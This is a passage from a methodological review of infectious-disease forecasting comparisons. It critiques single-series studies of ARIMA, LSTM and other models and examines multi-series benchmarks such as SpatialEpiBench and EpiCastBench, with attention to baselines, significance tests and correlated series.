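Simulations can favour models that resemble the simulator. Béchade and colleagues' hospital SIR models started from one infected person in a population of a million, as the simulated epidemics did, and where the researchers fixed the recovery times, they chose values in line with CovaSim's averages. A forecaster in a new outbreak would have to guess these numbers. The vector autoregression had a different advantage, because it received exact daily figures for infections and mobility. When the researchers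 supplied those inputs less often, its error rose for intervals up to about 20 days, while the mobility model's did not. They suggest that the mobility model is preferable when the inputs arrive weekly or less often.

*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) shows that a ranking from simulated epidemics can reverse on real data. Physics-informed neural networks are trained with an added penalty for departing from a set of epidemic equations. The mechanistic model forecast better in the synthetic scenarios, but its forecasts worsened on real data, where the neural network had lower errors. The simulator for the synthetic scenarios used the same age-structured epidemic dynamics as the models. Real data departed from those equations, and the mechanistic model had less freedom to adapt than the neural network.

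Some simulations also leave out the chance events that shape small outbreaks. The cholera simulations use deterministic models and add noise only to the observed counts. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* studies outbreaks that are bound to die out because each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Even with perfectly known parameters, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds its mean unless infected people recover or leave circulation more than about 2.4 times as fast as they infect others. In such an outbreak, a worse model could easily forecast more accurately than the correct model with the correct parameters.

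The study has other gaps. CovaSim's mobility patterns were fixed in advance, so the simulated people did not become more cautious as hospitals filled. Béchade and colleagues also assumed that hospital counts had no delays or errors, and they left out machine learning models such as LSTMs.

Most of these omissions make forecasting look easier than it is. If the true model fails with 30 days of tidy simulated data, a model of a real outbreak is unlikely to do better on the same kind of data. But real forecasters may know things the simulated ones did not, such as the size of past influenza seasons or the infectious period from studies of patients. Karami and colleagues found that adding counts of currently infectious and recovered people to new cases narrowed the intervals substantially, so a short history can be more informative when it includes more than one kind of data.

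Model rankings from simulated epidemics are less likely than these limits to carry over to real ones, and checking them requires real data. Béchade and colleagues did this with Swedish hospital numbers from 2020. Two combinations of the 14 models, a plain median and a weighted average that changes with the current reproduction number, beat the two best single models. The weighted average did slightly better than the median, with a weighted interval score of 73.8 against 77.4. A difference of about 5% on one series from one country is too little to establish which combination is better.

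## Published comparisons on one or a few epidemic series

Researchers can rerun a simulated epidemic but not a real one. Many claims that one forecasting model beats another rest on real counts from one country or a few, as in Mahmud and colleagues' Malaysian comparison.

*Predictive Modeling for Pandemic Forecasting* (Baker, Ziran and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on daily COVID-19 cases in New Zealand and five of its trading partners. *Comparison of ARIMA and LSTM for prediction of hemorrhagic fever* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) forecast one disease in China from monthly, weekly and daily counts. *The Prediction of Influenza-like Illness and Respiratory Disease Using LSTM and ARIMA* (Tsan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used up to ten years of weekly cases from Taichung, Taiwan. *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* (Bleichrodt, Luo and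 colleagues, 2024) has the most careful design of the group and ran twelve models on the 2022–2023 mpox epidemic.

| Study | Series and length | Held out | Horizon | Baseline | Test of the difference | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Daily COVID-19 cases, six countries, 4 weeks to about three years | Last 7 to 28 days | Apparently up to 28 days | None | P-values against an undefined baseline | LSTM and ARIMA "consistently outperform Prophet" |
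| Mahmud and colleagues | Daily COVID-19 counts, Malaysia, 258 days | Last 39 days | One week for the plotted forecasts, otherwise unclear | None | Diebold-Mariano, significant for deaths only | The hybrid "consistently achieves the lowest error rates" |
| Zhang and colleagues | Haemorrhagic fever, China, seven years | 2019 | One step, or up to a year | None | None | "ARIMA was better than LSTM for monthly and weekly forecasting" |
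| Tsan and colleagues | Weekly respiratory illness, Taichung, 261 or 520 weeks | Last 20% for ARIMA | Apparently one week for LSTM, one or two years for ARIMA | None | None | LSTM "generally outperforms ARIMA by three to seven times" |
| Bleichrodt and colleagues | Weekly mpox cases, nine series, 11-week histories | About 28 origins per series | One to four weeks | ARIMA | None | Their models "outcompeted other models across most locations" |

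Only the mpox study specified a baseline, which was a fitted ARIMA model rather than something as simple as repeating the last count.

### Six countries and seven lengths of data

Baker and colleagues compared ARIMA, an LSTM and Prophet, a program from Facebook that adds together a trend, repeating seasonal patterns and holiday effects. They ran each model on the last 4, 8, 10, 20, 30 and 40 weeks of data and on the full record. For the three shortest lengths they held back the final quarter of the data, and for the others the final four weeks. They scored the models with a weighted sum of three measures:

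$$\text{WSM}=W_1(1-R^2)+W_2\,\text{MAPE}+W_3\,\text{NRMSE}$$

Here $R^2$ compares the model's squared error with the variance of the observed counts, and NRMSE is the root mean squared error, scaled to allow comparison between countries. A lower score is better. The paper does not give the values of the weights. The table shows the scores for New Zealand and, in the last column, the model with the best average over all six countries.

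| Weeks of data | Test days | ARIMA | Prophet | LSTM | Best in New Zealand | Best six-country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 0.755 | 0.764 | 2.173 | ARIMA | Prophet |
| 8 | 14 | 1.080 | 1.685 | 0.623 | LSTM | LSTM |
| 10 | about 18 | 1.184 | 3.973 | 0.762 | LSTM | ARIMA |
| 20 | 28 | 0.730 | 7.466 | 0.553 | LSTM | LSTM |
| 30 | 28 | 0.731 | 7.926 | 0.933 | ARIMA | ARIMA |
| 40 | 28 | 0.731 | 7.859 | 0.677 | LSTM | LSTM |
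| Full record | 28 | 0.732 | 1.943 | 0.864 | ARIMA | ARIMA |

The best model across the six countries changes at every step as the history grows, alternating between LSTM and ARIMA from 8 weeks onwards. This looks more like two models of similar accuracy and a lot of noise. If one model needed more history than the other, the lead should change only once or perhaps twice.

The rows for 20 weeks and longer use the same 28 test days and differ only in training history. In New Zealand, ARIMA's score changes little, from 0.730 to 0.732, while the LSTM's goes from 0.553 to 0.933, then to 0.677 and 0.864, with no trend. Some of this variation may come from the random weights that training starts from. The same network fitted twice to the same data can forecast quite differently. Tsan and colleagues trained each of their LSTMs five times, and for one of them, on ten years of influenza-like illness,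 the root mean squared error (RMSE) ranged from 335 to 735. Baker and colleagues report a single score for each setting, so the LSTM's win at 20 weeks could come from a lucky training run.

The study's 42 combinations of country and length cover only one test month per country, probably the same calendar month in all six. Each window ends with the latest data, so every comparison within a country scores forecasts for some part of the same final 28 days.

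With the full record, the winner also depends on the country.

| Country | ARIMA | Prophet | LSTM | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.466 | 0.677 | 0.622 | ARIMA |
| China | 1.076 | 0.661 | 1.188 | Prophet |
| Germany | 1.618 | 1.541 | 1.903 | Prophet |
| Japan | 0.513 | 2.163 | 0.414 | LSTM |
| New Zealand | 0.732 | 1.943 | 0.864 | ARIMA |
| United States | 0.734 | 6.243 | 0.911 | ARIMA |
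| Average | 0.856 | 2.205 | 0.984 | ARIMA |

In Baker and colleagues' comparison, Prophet averages 2.205 over all six countries and ranks last. They report its average as 0.960, which would put it ahead of the LSTM, but that is the mean of only the first three countries.

For the shorter lengths, the paper describes the other countries' results in words. With 4 weeks of data, Prophet had the best score in more countries than either ARIMA or the LSTM and scored below 0.2 in Japan. With 8 weeks, it scored below 0.4 in Japan and the United States. With 10 weeks, it again had the best score in the most countries but had the worst average, and ARIMA had the best single score, in Australia. In Japan, ARIMA scored below 0.3 and the LSTM below 0.4 with 30 weeks, and the LSTM also scored below 0.4 with 40. Some countries were easier to forecast during that month. With the full record, the country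 mattered far more than the choice between ARIMA and the LSTM. ARIMA's score differed by 1.15 between Australia and Germany, while its average lead over the LSTM was 0.13.

ARIMA's lead across the six countries is the best evidence in the study, because it draws on at least six series. A paired $t$ test on the six differences gives $t=2.46$ and a p-value of about 0.06, which slightly favours ARIMA. The test treats the countries as independent, although the same variants were spreading through several of them.

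According to the abstract, however, the LSTM was the most accurate model "in most cases". That is true for New Zealand, where it did best at four of the seven lengths, but not for the six-country averages, where it did best at three. ARIMA and the LSTM also did not beat Prophet "consistently", because Prophet had the best average at 4 weeks and did best in China and Germany with the full record.

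Baker and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the LSTM, 0.03 for ARIMA and 0.10 for Prophet, each against a baseline they do not define. They give no p-value for the LSTM against ARIMA, so these results do not settle which model is better. The errors printed beside the p-values are also odd. Those labelled RMSE match the weighted scores for New Zealand at 30 or 40 weeks, and those labelled mean absolute error (MAE) match weighted scores from Australia, Japan and New Zealand at different lengths.

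### The Malaysian hybrid

Mahmud and colleagues wrote of the "demonstrated superiority" of their hybrid ARIMA-LSTM model and reported a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 10.58%, a figure that appears only in their discussion. Their results tables give 6.43% for new cases, 8.06% for recoveries and 15.28% for deaths, which average 9.9%. The discussion gives 2.626% for deaths.

The discussion also states that the LSTM beat ARIMA by a wide margin, but the tables show the reverse. ARIMA had the lower RMSE for new cases, recoveries (1,994 against 2,878) and deaths (60 against 156). The discussion may describe an earlier version of the analysis. The tables support only a much weaker claim, that the hybrid's RMSE was about 1% lower than ARIMA's for new cases and deaths and 0.01% lower for recoveries.

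A reader can check whether a study scored its models on the same days. By definition, $1-R^2$ is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the observed counts, so

$$\text{variance of the observed counts}=\frac{\text{MSE}}{1-R^2}$$

The variance depends only on the data, so it should be the same for every model scored on the same days. For new cases in Malaysia, it is 3.62 million for both ARIMA and the hybrid, but 4.21 million for the LSTM. The LSTM's variance also differs from the other two for recoveries and for deaths. The LSTM must have been scored on different days, perhaps because it needs the previous ten days as input and so starts later in the test period. This doesn't affect the comparison between the hybrid and ARIMA, but it means the LSTM's errors are not quite comparable with theirs.

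The only significant result was for deaths, where the Diebold-Mariano statistic for the hybrid against ARIMA was 3.11 (p = 0.0209). With 39 test days, that statistic would give a p-value of about 0.004. The reported p-value exactly matches a $t$ distribution with six degrees of freedom, so the test probably used seven days, most likely the week of 12 to 18 September that Mahmud and colleagues plot separately.

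In that week, ARIMA forecast about 225 deaths every day, while the country recorded 592 on the 12th and 463 on the 15th. Those two errors alone would make the mean squared error over the 39-day test period at least 4,906, but the table gives 3,606. The table and the plot must therefore describe different forecasts. Probably the table is based on predictions updated every day and the plot shows a forecast made a week ahead.

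The hybrid model's significant advantage over ARIMA appears to rest on one week of deaths. Mahmud and colleagues' own diagnostic tests showed that the ARIMA model fit poorly. Its errors on the fitted data were strongly correlated from day to day, which left an obvious pattern for a second model to pick up. A better-specified ARIMA might have removed the hybrid's advantage.

The design can support a claim of "superiority" at most for the held-out days. For deaths, even that is unclear, since ARIMA had the lower MAE. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single split and recommend walk-forward validation, also called rolling-origin evaluation. *Enhancing COVID‐19 Forecasting Accuracy in Malaysia Using a Hybrid ARIMA‐LSTM Model*, a follow-up by Mahmud, Musa and colleagues (2026), adds outside variables to the model.

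### One disease at three time scales

Zhang and colleagues fitted ARIMA and LSTM models to cases of haemorrhagic fever in China from 2013 to 2018 and forecast 2019. They kept the disease, country and test year the same and varied only the time interval over which cases were counted. Direct forecasting predicted all of 2019 from a single origin at the end of 2018, while rolling forecasting moved the origin forward one step at a time and refitted the model.

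| Scale | Forecast | ARIMA RMSE | LSTM RMSE | ARIMA MAPE | LSTM MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Direct | 205.6 | 355.0 | 13.1% | 43.2% |
| Monthly | Rolling | 108.4 | 247.5 | 8.5% | 34.2% |
| Weekly | Direct | 60.1 | 54.2 | 17.6% | 33.2% |
| Weekly | Rolling | 31.1 | 36.0 | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Daily | Direct | 14.2 | 13.2 | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| Daily | Rolling | 13.0 | 8.1 | 58.6% | 35.7% |

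The more accurate model varied with the time scale of the counts, the forecasting method and the error measure. ARIMA was clearly more accurate on monthly counts, and the LSTM was more accurate on daily counts. On weekly counts, ARIMA was more accurate with rolling forecasts. With direct forecasts, the LSTM had a lower RMSE and an MAE that was lower by less than 1%, but ARIMA's MAPE was about half the LSTM's.

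Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to sample size and the structure of the data. They argue that the 84 monthly counts were too few for a neural network and showed a clear trend, whereas the daily series had over 2,500 noisier points. This is plausible, and consistent with how flexible models perform when trained on short histories. But the daily result may have another explanation. The daily ARIMA model used the five previous days and one previous error, so it had no term for the same weekday a week earlier. If hospitals reported fewer cases at weekends, which is common, the LSTM could learn the weekly rhythm from its longer input and ARIMA could not. Including a baseline that repeats the count from seven days before would have shown how much of the LSTM's lead came from this weekly rhythm.

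Changing the scale changes the forecast horizon as well as the amount of data, because one step ahead is a day on the daily series and a month on the monthly one. Adding up the direct daily and weekly forecasts into monthly totals would have put all six models on the same target. Without that step, the study shows which model did better at each scale in 2019, but not which scale a health agency should use. It also has only one test year, with the disease's usual two seasonal peaks, so a different year could have reversed the closer results.

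### Comparisons that are not like for like

Tsan and colleagues reported the largest gap among these studies. For influenza-like illness over ten years, the LSTM models had an average RMSE of 517 and ARIMA had 8,174.

Their published procedure suggests that the two models were given different forecasting tasks. ARIMA trained on the first 80% of the ten-year series and forecast the remaining 104 weeks, apparently from a single origin. The LSTM procedure uses only the first 100 weeks, trains on 80 of them and tests on the rest, and predicts each week from the previous five. If the program ran as printed, the LSTM forecast one week ahead over at most 20 weeks early in the series, while ARIMA forecast up to two years ahead over weeks at the end. The LSTM also received air pollution and weather data, which ARIMA did not.

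This would explain why ARIMA did worse with ten years of data than with five, since its test period and longest horizon doubled from about one year to two. It would also mean that the factor of three to seven has almost nothing to do with the merits of neural networks.

*Integrating distributed lag non-linear models and deep learning*, published in 2026, reported a still larger gap for influenza. It trained its models on data from 2018 to 2022 and tested them on the share of influenza tests that came back positive in 2023. The LSTM's MAE for influenza A was 0.009, against 0.136 for ARIMA and 0.138 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. For influenza B, XGBoost's error was about 35 times the LSTM's. Good forecasting models rarely differ by such large factors on noisy surveillance data. More likely, one model had information the others lacked or forecast less far ahead, and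 a reader should rule out both explanations before crediting the model.

Later papers have cited findings about a few respiratory series as general statements about models, without giving the length of the test period. *Hybrid time series and machine learning models for forecasting cardiovascular mortality*, a 2025 paper on deaths from heart disease in India, cites the Taiwan study as evidence that LSTM is more accurate than ARIMA, particularly with long datasets. Mahmud and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues for the LSTM's accuracy with 20 weeks of data.

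### Sequential forecasts of mpox

Mpox spread in 2022 to many countries that had been free of it, so forecasters had little past data to learn from. Bleichrodt and colleagues forecast weekly cases in Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and the world. For the United States they used two sets of counts, one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and one from the website Our World in Data, for a total of nine series. Each week from July 2022 to January 2023, they refitted every model to the last 11 weeks of data and forecast one to four weeks ahead, which gave about 112 forecasts per model for each series.

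Eight of the twelve models were versions of two frameworks that members of the same group had developed. Both describe an epidemic as a sum of smaller overlapping ones. Each of these follows a logistic curve with its own final size, so the total can have several peaks or a plateau. The other four models were ARIMA, Prophet, a straight line and a generalised additive model (GAM), which fits a smooth curve through time.

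| Series | Best model overall |
|---|---|
| Brazil, United Kingdom, World | Sub-epidemic model, equal-weight average |
| United States (Our World in Data) | Sub-epidemic model, equal-weight average |
| Canada, Spain | Sub-epidemic model, weighted average |
| Germany | Sub-epidemic wave model |
| France | ARIMA |
| United States (CDC) | GAM |

The group's eight models led in seven of the nine series. If all twelve models were equally good, those eight would lead in about six series by chance, so the count of wins is weak evidence. The margins are better evidence. In Canada, the best sub-epidemic models had a mean squared error 84% to 88% lower than ARIMA's, and the gap in Germany was similar.

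The two American series describe the same epidemic, but the difference in how the cases were compiled was enough to change which model scored best. Four weeks ahead, the equal-weight sub-epidemic average had a weighted interval score (WIS, lower is better) of about 200 on the Our World in Data counts, compared with about 340 for the GAM. On the CDC counts, it scored about 1,200, roughly five times the GAM's score of about 230.

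Bleichrodt and colleagues explain the exceptions by the shapes of the curves. The French epidemic had long, nearly straight stretches that suit ARIMA, and the CDC curve was smooth enough for the GAM. These explanations may be right, but they came after the results were known. Testing them would require classifying new curves by shape and predicting the best model for each before comparing the forecasts.

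The design removes several of the weaknesses above. Refitting at every origin prevents a single lucky boundary from deciding the result, all the models forecast the same weeks, and the WIS rewards forecasts that state their uncertainty accurately. The remaining limits come mostly from the epidemic. About three quarters of the origins fall in September or later, when cases were declining worldwide. Errors measured in cases are largest near the peak, however, so a few weeks in the summer of 2022 probably dominate the averages. The established statistical models won most often while cases were rising, and the sub-epidemic averages won afterwards. The countries also shared one global wave, and the world series includes their cases. Bleichrodt and colleagues ran no significance test, and they made and scored all the forecasts with counts downloaded in August 2023, so the models never had to forecast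 from incomplete recent data.

### Has testing practice improved?

In 2020, Lauer and colleagues wrote that formal tests of forecast differences had "not yet become common practice" in infectious disease forecasting. Researchers mostly compared the models' errors and reported which was smaller.

Some recent comparisons test whether the difference in forecast accuracy is statistically significant. *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*, from 2021, applied Diebold-Mariano tests, adjusted the p-values for the number of comparisons and checked that the loss differentials were stable over time. *On the Implementation of the Artificial Neural Network Approach*, from 2023, used the same test on 45 test days. Mahmud and colleagues also used it in 2025, and the 2026 benchmark *EpiCastBench* includes significance testing in its evaluation.

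Other comparisons still report no test of the differences between models, including those by Zhang and colleagues, Tsan and colleagues, and Bleichrodt and colleagues. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* omitted one because it was unclear how best to test differences across many models. These examples suggest that testing has become more common since 2020 but is not standard, although a handful of papers is too few to show how common it is.

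A test would not fix the more basic problem of which data researchers use to evaluate their models. Qi and colleagues' review of childhood diarrhoea models, published in November 2026, screened 20,662 records and kept 38 studies, 30 of them from after 2020. Sixteen population-level studies did no out-of-sample testing over time, and most of these judged their models by how well they matched the data used to fit them. Three of the 16 still reported forecasting errors such as MAE or RMSE. Qi and colleagues also found that studies with stronger validation usually had larger datasets or data from several sites. Their review covers only one disease, and fields with richer surveillance, such as influenza, may do better.

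*Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases* (July 2026) covers 111 series but still splits each one into training and test periods only once, with no rolling windows. Its forecasts for China run 40 months ahead from a single origin.

The EPIFORGE guidelines, *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, recommend that researchers justify their validation period and report whether they were blinded to the validation data. Shen and colleagues did part of this in their 2026 study of a tick-borne disease in Jiangsu. They fixed the boundary between the training and test periods in advance and kept each model's specification from the training period while forecasting the 24 test months in sequence. Fixing the boundary in advance requires no extra data and rules out split mining if researchers keep to it.

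### The case for comparing models anyway

In a new outbreak, a short series may be the only data available. When Bleichrodt and colleagues' group began publishing mpox forecasts in late July 2022, most of the affected countries had only a few months of counts. Waiting for adequate data before comparing models would have meant choosing one without any evidence from the outbreak itself. Lauer and colleagues' defence of simple comparisons applies here because forecasts of a new outbreak are made before the outcomes are known.

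Short comparisons can also screen out models that fail badly. The Malaysian LSTM's error for deaths was more than twice ARIMA's, and no plausible difference in test days would close that gap. Twenty weeks of data is enough to detect a failure of that size, but not to separate two models that differ by 5%.

A bad result, like a good one, can be specific to the series and period tested. In New Zealand, Prophet scored about ten times worse than ARIMA with 20, 30 and 40 weeks of data. Screening on those results would have discarded it. Yet with 4 weeks of data its score was within 0.01 of ARIMA's, and with the full record it was the best model in China and Germany. The three bad scores also come from the same test month. If Prophet extended a trend that had just turned, its forecasts for all 28 days would miss in the same direction, and the failure would amount to one mistake counted 28 times.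 Such screening rejects only a model with particular settings, fitted to a particular history and used to forecast a particular phase of the epidemic.

Screening also needs a simple baseline, because the best of the models compared may still be poor. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (2024) found that about two thirds of the COVID-19 case models on the CDC's platform failed to beat a forecast of no change. *Forecasting upper respiratory tract infection burden using high-dimensional time series data* (2023) shows that even a small study can easily include such a baseline. It started from the first 60% of its data, retrained four models every week with a separate version for each horizon, and scored them alongside their simple average and a forecast that repeats the latest count.

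Taken together, the small studies so far provide little evidence on whether ARIMA or LSTM forecasts better. ARIMA did better in Jiangsu and Malaysia, the LSTM did better on chickenpox in Chongqing and on the tick-borne disease in Shandong, and results on haemorrhagic fever were split. Counting wins mixes horizons, error measures and test periods, and it leaves out any comparison that a team ran and did not publish. Individual forecasts with their dates, like those Bleichrodt and colleagues published, would be far more useful than a list of winners, because a later researcher could score them all on the same terms.

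## Benchmarks across many epidemic series

A benchmark scores the same models on many series, using the same horizons and error measures, and reports each model's losses as well as its wins. It is therefore the natural way to test a general claim about which model is better. The strength of that test depends on how many of the series provide independent evidence.

### How much extra series add

Suppose a researcher compares two models on $m$ series and averages the loss differential over the test weeks of each one. If these $m$ averages all have variance $s^2$, and every pair of them has correlation $c$, the variance of their overall mean is

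$$\frac{s^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)c\right]$$

For independent series it would be $s^2/m$. The *effective number of series* is therefore

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)c}$$

| Correlation $c$ | 10 series | 50 series | 200 series | Upper limit ($1/c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Fifty regions with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent series, and adding more regions barely helps. In the 20-week example with correlated weeks, the new model led by 15 deaths a week with a standard error of 9.35, for a statistic of 1.60. If the average lead over 50 such regions were also 15, the statistic would be 2.25, which is significant. With 5,000 regions it would be 2.27, the same as with one additional independent epidemic as long as the first.

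Here $c$ is the correlation between the regions' loss differentials. Errors that both models share cancel out in these differentials, so $c$ can be well below the correlation between the regions' epidemic curves. It will be high if the regions peak together and one model forecasts the turning point better, because that model then has the lower loss in every region in the same weeks.

Adding waves provides much more evidence than adding regions. If the correlation is 0.5 within a wave and zero between waves, 50 regions followed through four waves are equivalent to about eight independent series, while 200 regions in one wave are equivalent to only about two. Adding diseases also adds independent epidemics, but a model that performs better on average across influenza, dengue and measles may not be better for dengue.

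Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, used five models to forecast cases in six large US states from 51 weekly starting dates within one pandemic year. A Gaussian process, which fits a flexible smooth curve and estimates uncertainty, had the best score in all six states. If the models were equally good and the states independent, the same model would score best in all six about once in 3,125 tries. For forecasts two weeks ahead, however, its lead over two of the other four models was not significant. It did particularly well when cases were falling, so if cases fell in several states at the same time, its results there would not be independent evidence.

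A test that compares forecasts across many epidemic series has to allow for correlation between the series. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) develops two kinds of test. The first checks whether two forecasters are equally accurate on average over all series and dates, and the second checks whether they are equally accurate in every one of several groups of series. The paper applies these tests to economic forecasts, but an epidemic forecaster could group series by disease, so that better accuracy on influenza would not hide worse accuracy on dengue. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) tests 17 neural models on influenza data, separately over time and across regions.

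*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses "cherry-picking" to mean selecting a few unrepresentative datasets, whether deliberately or at random. Such a selection can significantly distort how good a model looks, even as the number of datasets grows.

### Eleven datasets and the last value

In *SpatialEpiBench*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) tested 11 models that forecast each region partly from its neighbours' data. They used 11 datasets, nine daily and two weekly, covering US, Canadian and Australian states or provinces. Three baselines treated each region separately: repeating the last value, a simple ARIMA, and DLinear, a linear model that splits a series into a trend and a remainder. Every eight time steps, they retrained each model from scratch on the latest 100 observations and forecast from the next eight origins. Forecasts extended up to 28 days or four weeks ahead.

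Every model was more accurate than repeating the last value in less than half of its forecasts, and almost all had clearly higher errors than this baseline. Almost no model was more accurate than the baseline during outbreaks either, even though repeating the last value should fail while cases are rising. Some models had errors up to 12% higher in those periods, and all of them forecast too little growth. For weekly influenza-like illness, every model was less accurate than the baseline one week ahead, but some were slightly more accurate four weeks ahead.

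The researchers also added epidemic knowledge to the models, such as calendar effects or the equations of an SIR model. These additions hurt the models more often than they helped. When the researchers picked the best combination for each model and dataset, the error fell by 9% on average, and some models then beat the last-value forecast. They call this setting optimistic because a forecaster would have to know the best combination beforehand.

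They doubled the training history to 200 observations for five datasets, two of them from a supplementary set. The table gives the best method on each dataset and its root mean squared error, which can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Best method | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 cases | DLinear | 0.914 | 0.818 |
| US influenza-like illness | STGCN, which uses neighbouring regions | 0.824 | 0.811 |
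| US COVID-19 hospital admissions | ARIMA | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Italian COVID-19 cases | Last value | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| US hospitalisations for RSV, a respiratory virus | Model from an automated search, without neighbours' data | 0.687 | 0.711 |

A different method performed best on each of the five datasets. Using a longer history did not change which method was best on any of them, and it made one forecast worse. A researcher who had only one of these datasets could have published a sound comparison in favour of any of the five methods, depending on which dataset it was.

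The choice of baseline also matters. For influenza-like illness, repeating the value from the same week a year earlier gave an error of 0.82, while repeating the last value gave 1.08. The neighbour-based STGCN did no better than this seasonal forecast. For weekly respiratory deaths, the seasonal forecast was worse, with an error of 1.09 against 0.58 for the last value.

These datasets represent fewer epidemics than their number suggests, because eight of the 11 describe the United States in the COVID-19 era, through cases, test results, doctor visits, hospital care and deaths. The same model could do very differently on COVID-19 cases and on doctor visits, which shows how much the type of data matters. But these eight datasets provide little evidence about how the models would do in another pandemic. Lyu and colleagues also used final counts, so their results do not include the effect of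 later corrections to the data.

### What this implies for claims from a single split

The benchmark includes three models designed for epidemics: Cola-GNN, EpiGNN and EARTH. According to Lyu and colleagues, the papers that introduced them used two, five and three epidemic datasets, respectively, and no rolling-origin evaluation. With rolling origins, all three models were usually less accurate than a forecast that repeats the last observed value.

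The earlier results could still be correct about their held-out data. A model can beat every rival network on one test period and still be less accurate than a forecast that repeats the last observed value. It can also win on one stretch of a series and lose on most others. The rolling results undermine the inference that a model that wins one such test will also be better when forecasts are made every week.

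These results do not show that the single split caused the difference, because Lyu and colleagues also changed the datasets, limited the input to 12 observations, trained on only 100 observations, and chose each model's settings once, in the first training window. For daily data, 100 observations cover about three months, which is often less than one wave, and a large network may need more. Isolating the effect of the split would require scoring the same fitted models on the same dates under both designs, as Monahan and da Silva did for air pollution.

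### Forty datasets, ranked

*EpiCastBench* covers 40 datasets and eight diseases. Of the datasets, 21 are on COVID-19, nine on dengue, two each on influenza, Zika, chikungunya and tuberculosis, and one each on measles and chickenpox. They range from 60 to 2,088 time steps in length, and each contains between 4 and 107 related series. The 15 models include tree-based methods, neural networks and two *pretrained forecasters*, TimesFM and Chronos-2, which are large networks trained on many other series that forecast a new one without further training. The forecast horizons were 7, 14 and 30 days for daily data, 4, 8 and 12 weeks for weekly data, and 6, 12 and 24 months for monthly data.

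The two pretrained models had the lowest median errors at every horizon. The researchers used two tests to check whether such differences could be due to chance. Both start by ranking the models on each dataset, from 1 (lowest error) to 15 (highest), and averaging each model's ranks.

The *Friedman test* has the null hypothesis that all the models are equally good, in which case every average rank should be close to 8. With $k$ models, $N$ datasets and average ranks $\bar R_j$, the statistic is

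$$\chi^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

With 15 models, the Friedman statistic must exceed 23.7 to be significant at the 5% level. At the longest horizon, TimesFM had an average rank of 2.21, which alone contributes 62 to the statistic over the 37 datasets for which the scaled error was available. The test rejected equality for every horizon and error measure, as it would whenever one model's average rank is far from the others, but it does not identify which models differ.

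*Multiple comparisons with the best* (MCB) calculates how far a model's average rank must be behind the best (lowest) average rank before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap. With 15 models, the usual formula gives a distance of about 3.4 ranks for 40 datasets and 6.8 for 10 datasets.

TimesFM ranked best at the long horizon and Chronos-2 at the medium and short ones, but the difference between them was not significant at any horizon. At the short horizon, Chronos-2 had the lower scaled error on 24 datasets and TimesFM on 15, with one tie. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The tree-based and other models were mostly significantly worse.

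Ranks are easy to interpret. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) proved that ordering models by average rank is the same as ordering them by how often they beat a randomly chosen rival. Their paper introduced *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks from many fields. TimesFM's average rank of 2.21 corresponds to beating a randomly chosen rival 91% of the time. But ranks don't measure the size of a win, so a 1% lead counts as much as a 50% lead.

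Both tests also treat the datasets as independent, but the 21 COVID-19 datasets are not, because they record the same pandemic. If the differences between two models' ranks had a correlation of 0.1 among the COVID-19 datasets and none elsewhere, the 40 datasets would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much as 10, and the distance needed for significance would double. The true correlation may be low, because the COVID-19 records end at different dates between May 2020 and May 2024. The pretrained models' lead over most rivals would probably remain significant even if the distance doubled, but smaller gaps might not.

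Some of the test periods are also very easy. The scaled error divides the average forecast error by the average change from one step to the next in the training history. On nine of the 40 datasets, the best short-term scaled error was below 0.1, and for COVID-19 in the Czech Republic it was 0.008. The counts in those test periods must have been almost flat, so the ranking on those datasets is weak evidence of how well the models forecast an active epidemic.

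In *EpiCastBench*, the "naive" model had the highest median errors of any model, which appears to contradict Lyu and colleagues. The paper describes this baseline as a random walk, which would mean repeating the last value, but its errors are too large for that. For Irish COVID-19 counts in November 2023, its root mean squared error was 47 cases a day, while the best models missed by about 3. Counts in such a quiet week could not have differed by 47 from one day to the next. Ireland recorded roughly 1.7 million cases over the whole period, an average of about 48 a day in each of its 26 counties. The baseline therefore seems to have repeated the average of the entire history. If so, beating it does not show that a model would beat a forecast that repeats the last value.

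The 15 models also ran with default settings and one random seed. A carefully tuned LSTM might have performed closer to the pretrained models, which need no such tuning.

### Outbreaks as the unit

In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) cut long weekly records into 10,799 separate outbreaks of 13 diseases in 248 locations, from smallpox in 1910 to COVID-19 in 2025. An algorithm smooths each record, cuts it at the valleys, and drops any piece shorter than 8 weeks or longer than a year. Treating outbreaks separately matches the problem a forecaster faces with a new disease, when there is one outbreak and no earlier season to learn from.

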